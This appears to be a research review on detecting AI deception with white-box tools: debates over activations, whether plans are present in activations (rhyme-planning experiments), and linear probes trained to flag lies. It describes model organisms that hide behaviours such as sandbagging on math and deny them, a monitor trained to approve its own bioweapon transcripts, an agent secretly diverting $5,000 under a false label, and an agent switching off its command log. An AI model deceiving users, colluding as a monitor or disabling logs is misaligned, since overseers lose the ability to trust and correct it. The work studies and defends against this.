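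This training could teach a debater how to use its tools and that using them is rewarded, but it is less clear that it would teach the debater what to look for. The secret-word policy learned to imitate a model that was following instructions to deny something, and a policy that arrived at deception by itself might represent it differently. Cooney and colleagues also question whether existing organisms hold the beliefs they are supposed to be concealing. If they don't, an inspector rewarded for finding a concealed belief would learn to find something else. One useful test would be to train the inspector on organisms built in one way and try it on organisms built in another. Even if it succeeded, it might not detect deception that nobody built on purpose.

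Some of the training data may not require deceptive models. Hollinsworth and colleagues train their probes on contextual falsehoods, which are easy to produce and label, and then test whether the probes also detect introspective ones. If this transfer works, a debater could learn from ordinary false statements and use model organisms mainly for testing.

### Evidence that the judge cannot read

Nobody appears to have published a trial of Hubinger's proposal, or of any debate in which debaters or critics receive activations. Other researchers have given tools for inspecting a model's internals to single auditors, who have no opponent to dispute their findings. The evidence about judges comes from debates over text.

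In the easiest cases, the judge would not need to understand activations, because Alice can use her access to Bob to find evidence that anyone can check. If she finds the title of the copied novel, the judge can compare the two books. In Christiano's oracle game, she can give the judge the string z, and one query confirms the cheat. The two identical denials are harder because there may be no such evidence. Alice's only argument would then be that certain numbers inside Bob mean he has a hidden goal.

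A dishonest Alice could make this case against an honest Bob using only genuine readings. If a test for deception gives a false alarm on 1% of the 64,000 lists of activations behind a 1,000-token transcript, Alice can choose from about 640 incriminating readings. The judge has a similar problem in the image experiment *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, having to classify a picture after seeing only 4 of its 36 cells. The debaters choose which cells to show, so they can pick real ones that favor their own side. In a debate about activations, Bob could answer by showing the unremarkable readings, or the judge could decide beforehand which layers and statements count.

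An opponent can't remove all of this freedom. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyzes a mathematical version of debate with cross-examination in which a debater reports a probability at each step of a computation. The rules have to tolerate small errors, so the debater can shift each report slightly up or down depending on some unrelated secret. This hardly changes its chance of winning, but the information it passes on grows in proportion to the number of rounds. A correct verdict therefore doesn't show that the debater had no other aim.

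The judge could also ask for an experiment. *Activation patching* replaces some of a model's activations with those from another run and checks whether the output changes. For example, *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* describes running a model on "Paris is the capital of" with activations from "Rome is the capital of" substituted in. Alice could predict how Bob's answers would change if software replaced the activations that she says carry his goal. The judge could then compare her prediction with what Bob writes. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes, but does not test, questioning a model during this kind of intervention so that a deceptive model has to reconcile its account with the results.

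A correct prediction would show that the activations affect the output, though Alice might still have misdescribed what they mean. Current agents are bad at this kind of testing. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), stronger models usually produced well-grounded hypotheses about what parts of a network do. They failed mostly when testing those hypotheses, because their plans were incomplete and their code didn't run.

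A judge that can check only a few claims may do worse than one that can check none. In the April 2026 experiment *limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated 106 questions about fictional worlds. Both debaters had the full description of each world. The judge saw only the transcript, but could ask another model a limited number of times whether the description supported a particular claim.

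| Questions allowed | Dishonest wins, 70B judge | Dishonest wins, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0% | not tested |

Some judges checked a true claim from the honest debater and got a misleading "no". One asked whether a penalty had been paid "without dispute". The description gave no information about a dispute, so the checker should have replied "not addressed". Other judges confirmed a true but irrelevant claim from the dishonest debater and then trusted the rest of the argument. A better checker might eliminate the misleading "no", and the 20-question result rests on only 39 debates. But judges could easily make both errors with activations. For example, a reading might confirm that Bob was representing the idea of deception when he was only discussing it.

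### Checking a critic or trusting it

Elasky and colleagues measured how judges treat a critic when everyone can see the same material. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic using the same model assessed the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. They compared this with *consultancy*, in which the solver defends its answer without a critic. They scored judges by macro-F1, which averages a judge's performance on correct answers with its performance on incorrect ones, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

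The critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings and had no significant effect in the other two. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge usually worked through the problem itself. In the other two, the critic had no real advantage, and the judge did less checking when it had a critic. With gpt-oss-20B as judge, the share of reviewed responses that included checking fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one.

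Even judges that checked were not very independent. Qwen3.5-35B checked in at least 97% of the reviewed debates, but its recall was 87.5% when the critic was right and 46.6% when the critic was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong on harder questions, which explains some of the drop, and the reviewers counted checking only where the judge's verdict was correct. Still, Elasky and colleagues think the judges were probably "just rubber stamping". Rebuttals rarely changed the verdict in the successful pairings, where judges who saw only the critic's opening statement gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time.

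Access to activations would make it easier for the critic to know more than the judge. A judge restricted to text can't beat chance on the two identical denials, so any working tool gives the critic an advantage. But the judge could no longer check the critic by solving the problem itself. It would have to repeat the critic's measurement or trust the critic, and these results suggest that many judges would trust the critic.

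### Who should hold the access

Alice is a good inspector partly because she is a copy of Bob. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* measured how much this helps by training several models to describe what activates particular directions inside Llama-3.1-8B. It tested them on full activations, which they had not seen in training. Another model used each description to predict where in a text the activation pattern would appear. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual locations, multiplied by 100.

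| What produced the description | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, an earlier version | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fine-tuned version | 46.9 |
| Copying the description of the most similar training example | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with activations first matched between the models | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, without that matching | 12.6 |

Family mattered much more than size. A model almost nine times larger did worse than a simple lookup, while close relatives did about as well as the model itself. This is good news for training on model organisms, since a debater should be able to read an organism made from its own weights. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that such results don't show introspection, because a model naturally works in its own representational space and any other model has to translate. That is mildly encouraging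 for choosing a critic, because translation can improve. The 70B model's score rose from 12.6 to 33.8 when the activations were matched first.

A copy of the policy may protect it. FAR.AI's team built a model that judges the safety of nearly all transcripts accurately, but always approves transcripts in which it has helped with bioweapons. It recognizes its own transcripts without a label. Because the team trained it to do this, the result shows that such a monitor is possible but is little evidence of how often one would arise. Debate gives copies an incentive to expose each other, since one wins when the other loses. That incentive is weaker for a model with goals beyond the debate, which is the kind the inspection is meant to catch.

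A weaker model from another family is less likely to share the policy's goals, and people may find it easier to trust. But it would probably be worse at reading the activations, and a capable policy might persuade it. FAR.AI's team demonstrated such persuasion by giving another model a programming problem and a single test case. That model writes a program that only returns the expected answer for that case, then argues that a general solution is unnecessary. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct accepted the program even after an explicit warning about this trick.

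The team's preferred alternative is a linear probe, a very simple classifier. A probe has no preferences or goals, so the policy can't recruit it as an ally. It also doesn't need to be as capable as the policy, because it relies on the policy's own representations. On long agent tasks, Hollinsworth and colleagues' best probes outperformed text-reading monitors that cost orders of magnitude more to run. But a probe may have learned to detect the wrong thing, and it lacks a language model's broad knowledge of the world, which could make it less reliable in unfamiliar situations. It also can't explain its score to a judge or answer an objection. And if an AI system chooses the probe's training examples, that system's loyalties become a concern again.

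A probe might still make cross-examination possible. FAR.AI's team suggests asking the policy whether it answered everything as a fully informed user would expect, filling in "yes" as its reply, and checking whether the probe detects a lie. The policy wouldn't choose its words, so it couldn't avoid the question with a vague answer as the dishonest physics debaters did. The team considers it an open question whether lie detectors are practical on answers that the policy didn't choose.

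## Whether a plan is present in the activations before it is carried out

Suppose an agent that manages a company's servers will at some point switch off the log of its own commands. How much a critic could learn from the agent's activations beforehand depends on where the plan is.

The agent may already have decided to switch off the log and be choosing its current command to prepare for that. If so, the activations that produce the command should contain information about the log, and altering that information should change what the agent does next.

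Alternatively, the agent's weights may dispose it to switch off the log when it meets a particular customer's name. Activations depend on the current input, so until that name appears, they may contain no sign of the disposition. The same is true of Christiano's example of a policy that turns against its users once someone factors RSA-2048. The agent might compare every name it sees with the trigger name, but a comparison that finds no match could look much like ordinary reading. Some model organisms have a dormant disposition of this kind and pursue a hidden goal only for certain users. To find one, the critic has to find the input that triggers it or study the weights.

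The plan may also be outside the network. If the agent wrote it in a file yesterday, today's activations may not contain it until the agent opens the file. If ten copies of the agent each carry out one harmless-looking part, each copy's activations may contain only that part.

Finally, the agent may deny tampering by reflex, without basing its answer on a belief. A critic could then find that the agent recognized the type of question but find no belief contradicting its answer, so the denial could be false without being a lie.

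### Rhymes chosen in advance

The clearest evidence of plans in activations comes from poetry. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To find out whether the model chose "rabbit" before starting the second line or on reaching its end, they used a *cross-layer transcoder*, a second network that re-expresses a model's activations as a long list of *features*. Nearly all features are zero on any one input, and each ideally stands for a single concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the newline between the two lines, before the model had written any of the second.

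The researchers then suppressed those features and added one for "green" from a different poem, trying each position in the prompt. The edit changed the final word only when they made it at the newline, as Jacopin (2026) recounts in *Planning or Improvisation?*. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding the feature for a chosen word made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time. Suppressing "rabbit" also changed the middle of the line. The model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", without the comparison that had led up to the rabbit. However, the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, either because the transcoder missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

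A black-box critic can already tell that the second line should rhyme with "grab it", but it can't tell whether the model has chosen "rabbit" or "habit" until the model writes the word.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that being able to read a future word from a model's activations is not enough to show that the model planned it. If a model is counting 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe can probably predict many of its future tokens, but the task needs no plan. For a word to count as planned, they require that a representation of it cause the model both to produce the word later (*forward planning*) and to write a lead-in that suits it (*backward planning*). Given "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and deleting that representation may stop it from naming the city. But the model would probably have written "is" next anyway, so it has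 not planned backward.

In the simplest test, the model continues the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" and has to write "an" because "accountant" comes next. Qwen-3 models with up to 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter version chose "an" in over 80% of the cases that required it. Setting the "accountant" features to zero made models that had succeeded do worse on these cases, and multiplying the features by five helped models that had failed.

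### Present but unused

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (*What's the plan?*, 2026) looked for planned rhymes in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations over lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference to the activations at a single token. This usually changed the rhyme of the next line and some of the words before the rhyming word. In Gemma 2 9B, "Soaring above where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They conclude that even models with a billion parameters plan.

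Other experiments suggest that most of these models, unlike Haiku, don't store a plan at the newline. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained probes to predict the coming rhyme from the newline's activations, and the probes worked well on the largest models of three families. They then used activation patching to test whether the models relied on that information. For example, they ran a model on a line ending in "fright" but substituted activations from the same line ending in "fear". When this worked, the model wrote "and hoped that someone would appear". The table gives the share of lines that switched to the substituted rhyme when Ma and Rui replaced every layer's activations at one token.

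| Model | Replaced at the last word of the first line | Replaced at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the newline, and five of its attention heads (subunits of the attention modules) accounted for most of the effect. The other models attended back to the rhyme word at the end of the first line when producing the rhyme. Maar and colleagues intervened at whichever position and layer worked best in each model, and in most models the best position was that same word. Changing the activations there can change the rhyme even if the model hasn't yet selected a word, because the model uses information from that position later.

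Jacopin reached a similar result with four smaller models. Replacing everything at the newline changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without any replacement. Jacopin treats this as a limit on where Anthropic's finding applies, not a refutation of it. Hanna and Ameisen could steer the larger Qwen-3 models toward a new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the steered lines led up to the new rhyme no better than the original lines did. They did find some shorter plans, such as a feature for "night" that became active before the model wrote "in the night".

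So a critic with a probe at the newline would find a "plan" in Llama-3.1-70B that the model wasn't using there. *Before the Choice* (2026) gives three reasons why a decoder might find a possible future in a model's activations. The model may have worked out the consequences of that future, the model may only represent facts about the situation that imply it, or the decoder may have learned to reconstruct it. The paper also cites evidence that models retain information about correct continuations they don't use. A critic that finds a way to switch off the log in an agent's activations still has to establish that the agent intends to use it.

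### How far ahead

On ordinary text, Ma and Rui's probes predicted the word eight tokens ahead no better than word frequencies did. *ParaScopes* (2025) decoded broad information about the next paragraph, such as its topic, from Llama 3.2 3B's activations at a paragraph break, and compares this to seeing 5 to 10 tokens ahead. The model seemed to form or revise its outline at the break. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) also found that the signal fell sharply with distance, although it strengthened as context accumulated.

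When models reason in writing, their activations don't seem to contain the conclusion much before the written reasoning reaches it, at least on problems that need several steps. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to determine whether a digit appears an odd or even number of times in a sequence, then tried to predict its final answer from its activations as it counted. Their predictions were right about half the time, which is chance, until the model had counted the last digit, when accuracy rose above 90%. On easier questions, the activations contained an early hint of the answer, which the researchers attribute to pattern matching.

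In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) tested how many steps a model can plan without writing anything down. They used a maze with several equally long paths leading out from the center. Given the end of one path, the model had to name the first stop on it, which required tracing the path internally. Training rewarded only the final answer. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B learned to handle five steps. GPT-5.4, which they couldn't train and instead tested with examples in the prompt, managed seven. Models that they taught to write out the search solved twenty-step mazes after 20 training updates. The limit seems to depend mostly on which strategies training discovers, since models trained on five-step mazes could solve some with eight steps, and earlier work got small models to at least 15 by mixing easy and hard problems.

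We can conclude less about the server agent from these results than it may seem, because the agent could keep a general aim of switching off the log and work out the exact command an hour later, when the opportunity arises. None of these experiments tests for an aim that persists through a long task. Planning may also be increasing, since Hanna and Ameisen found more of it in larger models and suggest that reinforcement learning could encourage it. During ordinary pretraining, a model that fails to predict "an" still receives the correct "an" before it has to predict "accountant", whereas in reinforcement learning it has to continue from its own mistake. Hanna and Ameisen saw little complex planning in Qwen-3 but recommend monitoring for it because models might pursue secret goals.

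### Whether concealment requires the truth

*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, by FAR.AI's team, argues that even without a detailed plan, a policy may need to represent the truth to keep a false story consistent. It adds that strategic deception, such as deceiving only when the policy expects to get away with it or inventing plausible justifications for suspicious behavior, probably also requires the policy to represent that it is being deceptive.

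Suppose the agent tells a user that all its tests passed when three failed. The user then asks how long the tests took, whether the software is ready for release, and whether the log is available. The agent can tell the truth about the duration, but to hide the failures it has to lie about the release and find an excuse for withholding the log. The failures determine which answers it needs to falsify, so its computation has to use information about them.

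However, that information may enter the activations only when the agent needs it. The agent could look back at the log each time, as Llama-3.1-70B looks back at the rhyme word, and a critic reading other positions might miss the information. There is also less reason to expect a general representation of deception. The agent could represent "three tests failed" and "say that they passed" without any signal that would also appear when it lied about its goals. A detector for all kinds of lies needs such a signal.

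Smith and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic problem in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as honest or deceptive, which they need to test a detector. The label depends on what the model believes and is trying to do, as well as on whether its statement is false. In one of their examples, a system that looks up false answers in a cache can give the same answers as a strategic liar. Role-play is also hard to label. If a user asks a model to play a spy and the character denies being one, the model's words contradict a truth it represents, but it isn't trying to mislead the user.

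The argument from consistency partly survives this objection. If a policy adapts its story to unexpected questions, something in its computation must track what it is hiding, whether or not we call that a belief. Researchers can also test whether a representation affects behavior. Cooney and colleagues' model assumes the user is a woman. If changing the relevant activations changes the French *contente* to *content*, the representation guides the model's behavior much as a belief would. This would not show that the model intends to deceive, and its denial that it knows the user's gender could still be a reflex.

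The same doubt applies to the policy that slips "incidentally" into its physics answers. FAR.AI's team considers it reasonable to say that the policy knows its goal, since it reveals the goal when given the password. That response shows that the weights store the goal, but not whether the goal is active in the policy's computation when it answers "no" without the password.

### Plans kept outside the network

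In December 2022, Christiano and Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI alignment company, discussed what would happen once AI systems could store information outside themselves. Alfour expected systems with workspaces, such as notes on the internet, to move information to places that interpretability tools could not read. A system might store information in one part of its environment during training and switch to a better one after deployment. The developers, and even the system itself, might not notice. Interpretability tools could then show how each model represents its tools and the other models, but miss the dangerous reasoning that the models and tools carry out together.

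Christiano replied that models' long-term storage outside their weights consisted of text they wrote and later read, which people could supervise directly. He thought Alfour had in mind training that optimizes the stored information end to end, which could make it as hard to understand as a network's middle layers. He also asked why researchers couldn't study changes in how models represent information before the models become dangerous. He argued that frequent changes would give researchers many chances to observe them, and asked why a change that happens only once would come at about the time models become dangerous.

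The overseer Christiano described shares a network with the policy and sees everything the environment returns to it, such as a calculator's output. Alfour replied that the combined system of policy and tools could grow until the policy's own beliefs hardly mattered. Christiano partly agreed. He said that even with pencil and paper, a network could carry out kinds of thinking that don't happen inside it, and that the combined system could deliberately disempower humanity without the network representing this internally.

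The gap between seven and twenty steps in *The Depth Ceiling* suggests that models will need to write down many complicated plans. For now, this may help black-box critics, which can read the text. Activations could still help when the text is ambiguous. If the agent's file says "tidy up after the backup", its activations while reading the file might show that "tidy up" means switching off the log. When ten copies each hold one part of a plan, a critic would have to combine what it reads from all of them, and it may have no reason to connect them until several have acted.

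## Probes trained to detect statements the policy believes false

Researchers collect a policy's activations from many answers they already know to be honest or false, and train a probe to tell the two groups apart. This saves a critic the long task of working out which activations carry information about truth.

### From labeled answers to an alarm

A linear probe takes the activations h at one layer and one token, typically several thousand numbers, and computes

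p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The probe multiplies each activation by its weight in w and adds up the products and a constant, b. The function σ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability that the answer is a lie. Training adjusts w and b and leaves the policy unchanged.

Suppose h had only two numbers, with w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. A lie with activations (1.5, 0.5) gives a total of 2, so p = 0.88. An honest answer with activations (0.2, 0.9) gives −1, so p = 0.27. The penalty for each example is the negative logarithm of the probability the probe assigned to the correct label. The penalty is 0.13 for the lie and 0.31 for the honest answer, while for a lie that scored 0.27 it would be 1.31. Training makes many small changes to w and b to lower the average penalty.

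If the lies in a probe's training set were all about chemistry and the honest answers all about history, the probe would learn to detect chemistry. Researchers therefore often use pairs, such as an honest and a false answer to the same question. Pairing removes the topic as a clue, but others remain. When researchers obtain the lies by telling a model to lie, every lie also follows an instruction to lie, and the probe may learn to detect the instruction.

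To get a false-positive rate of 1%, researchers can score 1,000 honest answers and put the threshold just below the tenth-highest score. The rate will stay near 1% only on answers that resemble those thousand.

### Asking about the answer afterward

An answer may run to 200 tokens and contain a single false clause, so it isn't obvious which tokens a probe should read. One solution is to add a question after the answer, such as "Did you respond truthfully?", fill in "Yes." as the policy's reply, and read the activations on that reply. The policy can draw on the whole conversation when it processes the reply. If the earlier answer was a lie, "Yes." is also a lie, and it always has the same wording and comes directly after the question.

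Some conversations raise a probe's score whatever the reply. Hollinsworth and colleagues correct for this by scoring two copies of the transcript, one with each reply:

contrast score = score with the lying reply − score with the truthful reply.

An honest conversation about fraud might score 0.80 with "Yes." and 0.75 with "No.", a contrast of 0.05. A lie about a recipe might score 0.60 and 0.10, a contrast of 0.50. Without the subtraction, the honest conversation would look more suspicious than the lie.

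The follow-up question also allows a test without a probe, based on the probabilities that the policy gives to the two replies. The *self-report* score is

log p(No) − log p(Yes).

A policy may always reply "Yes" and still give "No" a probability of 3% after a lie and 0.1% after an honest answer. The self-report score would then rank the lie and the honest answer correctly. A critic needs the policy's token probabilities to compute this score, so the text alone is not enough, but the critic doesn't need the internal activations.

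Hollinsworth and colleagues compare four kinds of probe, all reading the same six layers. The simplest averages six linear probes, one per layer, at the last token of the reply. The second replaces each linear probe with a small neural network. The *EFC* ("early-fusion covariance") probe combines the layers at each token, then computes the average of the combined numbers and how they vary together across the question and reply. The *axial* probe is a small transformer that repeatedly compares activations across tokens and then across layers. For Qwen3.5-397B, the six linear probes have 24,582 parameters in total, and the axial probe has about 7.3 million, or 0.002% of the policy's parameter count.

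### Early probes and a corrected result

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) traces the approach to a 2023 paper in which Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on hidden states to predict whether a statement was true. The same year, Pacchiardi and colleagues detected lies without using activations, by asking the model unrelated questions after it had answered. In *Among Us* (2025), where models play the social deception game of that name, probes trained on a model told to pretend to be dishonest reached AUROCs above 0.95 in settings outside their training data.

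In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported at least 96% recall at a 1% false-positive rate with a method that later papers call the Apollo probe. When Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the probe, they could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. According to the original paper, the method averages each answer's token scores and sets a threshold that 1% of harmless answers exceed. The code instead pooled the tokens from all the answers and took the 99th percentile of their individual scores. With the threshold set as the paper describes, recall on a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%. The correction changes only the threshold, so the probe's AUROC would stay the same.

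### Prompted lies and trained lies

Most of the early evidence came from models that were no more capable than Llama 3.3 70B and had been prompted to lie. In June 2026, Cooney and colleagues tested detectors on a wider range of models and on lies that came from training.

Cooney and colleagues' first test uses trivia questions that a model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. They pair each question with one of 64 prompts that encourage honesty and one of 64 that induce lying, through direct instruction, pressure or role-play. Half of the lying prompts also tell the model to keep up the lie when challenged, which makes follow-up questions less informative. They ran about 5,000 samples on each of 31 open-weight models, which range from 2 billion to a trillion parameters.

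They compared four detectors. The first is GPT-5.5 Pro, a language model that judges the policy's answer together with its written reasoning. The second is the Apollo probe. The third, their own *Did-You-Lie* probe, reads the policy's activations at the token where it answers "yes" or "no" to a question about whether it just lied. This probe was trained on answers about which country a city is in, from a model told to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and deny it. The fourth, following Pacchiardi and colleagues, classifies the policy's answer probabilities on 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions.

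All four detectors did better on more capable models. The rank correlation between a model's score on a capability index and the detector's *balanced accuracy* ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers not flagged, so a detector that labels every answer the same way scores 0.5.

For the second test, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 model organisms from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. Together they have seven hidden behaviors, such as inventing citations about AI safety, praising Anthropic researchers' work uncritically, or doing badly on math questions asked in English. To make each organism, the researchers wrote a system prompt describing the behavior, collected the base model's answers to about 2,000 questions under that prompt, had GPT-5.5 lightly edit them, and trained the model to give the edited answers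 without the prompt. The organisms discuss their behavior in their reasoning but deny it in their replies.

The table gives median results for prompted lies by the two base models and for the organisms' denials.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
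| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Cooney and colleagues tested whether training caused the drop by giving an ordinary Qwen model the instructions about the user's gender as a prompt. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still scored about 0.5, so they apparently fail on this kind of lie whether the model is trained or prompted to tell it. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that fine-tuning lowered its scores.

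The judge that read the policy's reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the organisms. But Cooney and colleagues had removed every run in which the reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief, so they tested the judge only on lies that the reasoning largely revealed. The judge is much weaker when a policy writes no such reasoning, scoring 0.53 on prompted lies for Llama 3.3 70B.

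A gap of this kind can have causes other than fine-tuning. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.98 for detectors on two Llama models, but these figures pool prompted and spontaneous deception. The detectors scored 0.90 to 1.00 on prompted deception alone and 0.53 to 0.72 on spontaneous deception alone. This may be because they had partly learned to detect whether a model had been told to lie.

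### Establishing what a model believes

All these tests need examples in which the model believes the opposite of what it says. Asking the model does not reliably reveal what it believes. Without any special training, Llama 3.3 70B confessed to four of the hidden behaviors in 17.5% to 20% of the questions about them, while the two Qwen base models did so in at most 2.5%. A confession from a Llama organism is therefore weak evidence that it knows about its own goal.

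Labels based on what the model says elsewhere can also be wrong. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes telling Google's Gemini that it is Qwen. Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen under most questioning, and the paper concludes that the prompt had probably changed its belief, in which case the claim was false but not a lie. With less plausible prompts from a popular honesty benchmark, telling the model to stop role-playing almost always restored its usual identity.

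Researchers sometimes mislabel test examples because they have the facts wrong. One public test set contains models' answers to questions about dangerous science that were marked wrong and labeled as lies, on the theory that the models were lying to avoid helping with a weapon. When Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key, its results differed from the key on 34% of the examples labeled as lies and 13% of those labeled as honest, so some of the supposed lies may have been correct answers.

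Cooney and colleagues looked for the belief in their own organisms' written reasoning and tested whether it affected new tasks. The gender organisms built on the older Qwen model behaved as if they held the belief in 60% of held-out cases, compared with 78% for those built on the newer one. These tasks made the belief relevant without requiring it, so even a perfect organism would score below 100%. The math organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new math questions, some disguised as hedge fund interview puzzles.

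To label a false statement as a lie, researchers have to show that the model believes otherwise, which is already a form of lie detection. The test set can therefore contain only lies that some existing method can expose. Here the method was reading the model's reasoning, so a detector could do well even if it detects only deception that the model wrote down.

Whether researchers need to verify a model's beliefs depends on what they want from a detector. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a *weak hope*, that detectors will be one useful auditing tool among several, from a *strong hope*, that they will support claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G, with probability of at least 95%". A detector can meet the weak hope even if it responds to general misbehavior instead of lying, as long as it helps catch harmful acts, which researchers can test without knowing what the model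 believes. The strong hope requires verified beliefs, but evidence that a model holds a harmful goal would give researchers reason to expect more dangerous actions, whereas a single dangerous action might be a mistake. Cooney and colleagues consider the weak hope plausible and the strong hope far out of reach with current methods.

### Training on more kinds of falsehood

In October 2026, Hollinsworth and colleagues tried to improve probes by training them on more varied data. Their dataset, Falsehoods in Broad Settings (FIBS), has 163,016 transcripts in 28 families. About three quarters come from existing datasets with a follow-up question added. For example, a conversation may contain an honest or a false answer, then the question "Did you answer accurately?" and the reply "Yes" or "No". The label depends on the last reply, so a model counts as honest if it lies and then admits it. A probe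 therefore can't do well on these examples just by detecting earlier dishonesty.

Other transcripts come from deception games, from models under pressure to lie, and from assistants that continue a conversation in which they have already behaved badly. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong. Only 5.5% of the transcripts contain written reasoning, and nearly all come from models other than those whose activations the probes read.

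They then tested the probes on agents. In one run, a user asks an agent to repay some friends for a trip to Cabo, while a hidden system prompt tells it to send $5,000 to another account. The agent schedules that payment and labels it "Cabo trip - resort fees". After each step, software adds the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and computes the contrast score, for which "No." is the lying reply. Another model marks the step where the side task begins, and that step and all later ones count as positive cases.

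The probes were compared with text monitors, which are language models that read the user's request and the agent's actions, but not its reasoning or system prompt. For Qwen3.5-397B, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena, a set of office and banking tasks, and the best text monitor reached 0.977. On BashArena, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. The difference was much larger at a strict threshold, as the table shows for recall on BashArena at a 1% false-positive rate, with the probe and each monitor scoring the same steps.

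| Agent | EFC probe | Claude Haiku 5.5, reading text | Agent's own model, reading text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 73% | 35% | 42% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 66% | 51% | no usable threshold |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 48% | 76% |

This is good evidence for the weak hope, because the test depends on what the agents did, not on what they believed. However, the comparison favored the probes in several ways. Some commercial monitors refused to judge steps that looked like hacking, and Hollinsworth and colleagues counted each refusal as maximum suspicion. If a monitor gives more than 1% of honest steps the maximum score, no threshold can give a 1% false-positive rate, so its recall counts as zero. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to judge 3,434 of the Qwen agent's 21,720 steps on SHADE-Arena.

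Text monitors that rarely refused did better. On SHADE-Arena with Kimi K3 as the agent, GPT-6.1 Sol caught 65.1% of the positive steps at a 1% false-positive rate, slightly more than the best probe's 64.5%. With Nemotron-3 Ultra as the agent and a 5% false-positive rate, Claude Haiku caught 88.9% and the best probe caught 78.9%.

The monitors also weren't given the agent's reasoning, where the agent in the Cabo example writes that it now needs to handle the side task. Hollinsworth and colleagues left the reasoning out because they expect future models' reasoning to become less informative. Finally, the instruction to carry out the side task was in the agent's system prompt, so it could affect every activation the probe read, but it was not shown to the text monitors. This is private information in the sense used here, but a fairly easy kind, because an agent that acquired its goal in training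 would have no such instruction in its context.

The probes kept improving with more training data, up to the full dataset. The number of families made little difference once the dataset was large. With 39,000 transcripts, using 28 families instead of 14 changed the average AUROC by at most 0.005. The probes did much worse on the smallest models. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe caught only 14% of the positive steps of an agent with 2 billion parameters.

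### Falsehoods that the transcript does not settle

Hollinsworth and colleagues used three tests to see whether their probes also detect introspective falsehoods.

One test starts with multiple-choice questions that a model answers the same way ten times out of ten. The researchers then add a hint that the answer key marks a different option, and keep the cases in which the model switches without mentioning the hint in its visible answer. In these cases, the model is lying if it answers "Yes" when asked whether it would have given the same answer without the key. The axial probe separated these lies from honest answers almost perfectly on all but the smallest models, and the self-report score did so on most of them. A text critic that knew the subject might also do well, because it could notice that the hinted option was wrong.

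In a second test, models developed in China answered politically sensitive questions. All four probes reached AUROCs of at least 0.98 except on the smallest model, while self-report reached 0.70 to 0.96 on the Qwen models. The test excluded the 81% to 92% of answers that a judge found neither clearly deceptive nor clearly truthful. For each model, the truthful answers came from only 2 to 22 of the 90 questions, so differences in topic may have raised the probes' AUROCs.

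For the third test, Hollinsworth and colleagues used the seven organisms that Cooney and colleagues had made from the newer Qwen model, and trained one more to steer customers toward Bird Labs, a fictional company that rents out computing power. They asked each organism about its own goal, which it falsely denied having, and about the other organisms' goals, which it truthfully denied having. They then removed the organism's reasoning from the transcript and added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" The table compares the axial probe with the self-report score. Recall is measured at a false-positive rate of at most 2%.

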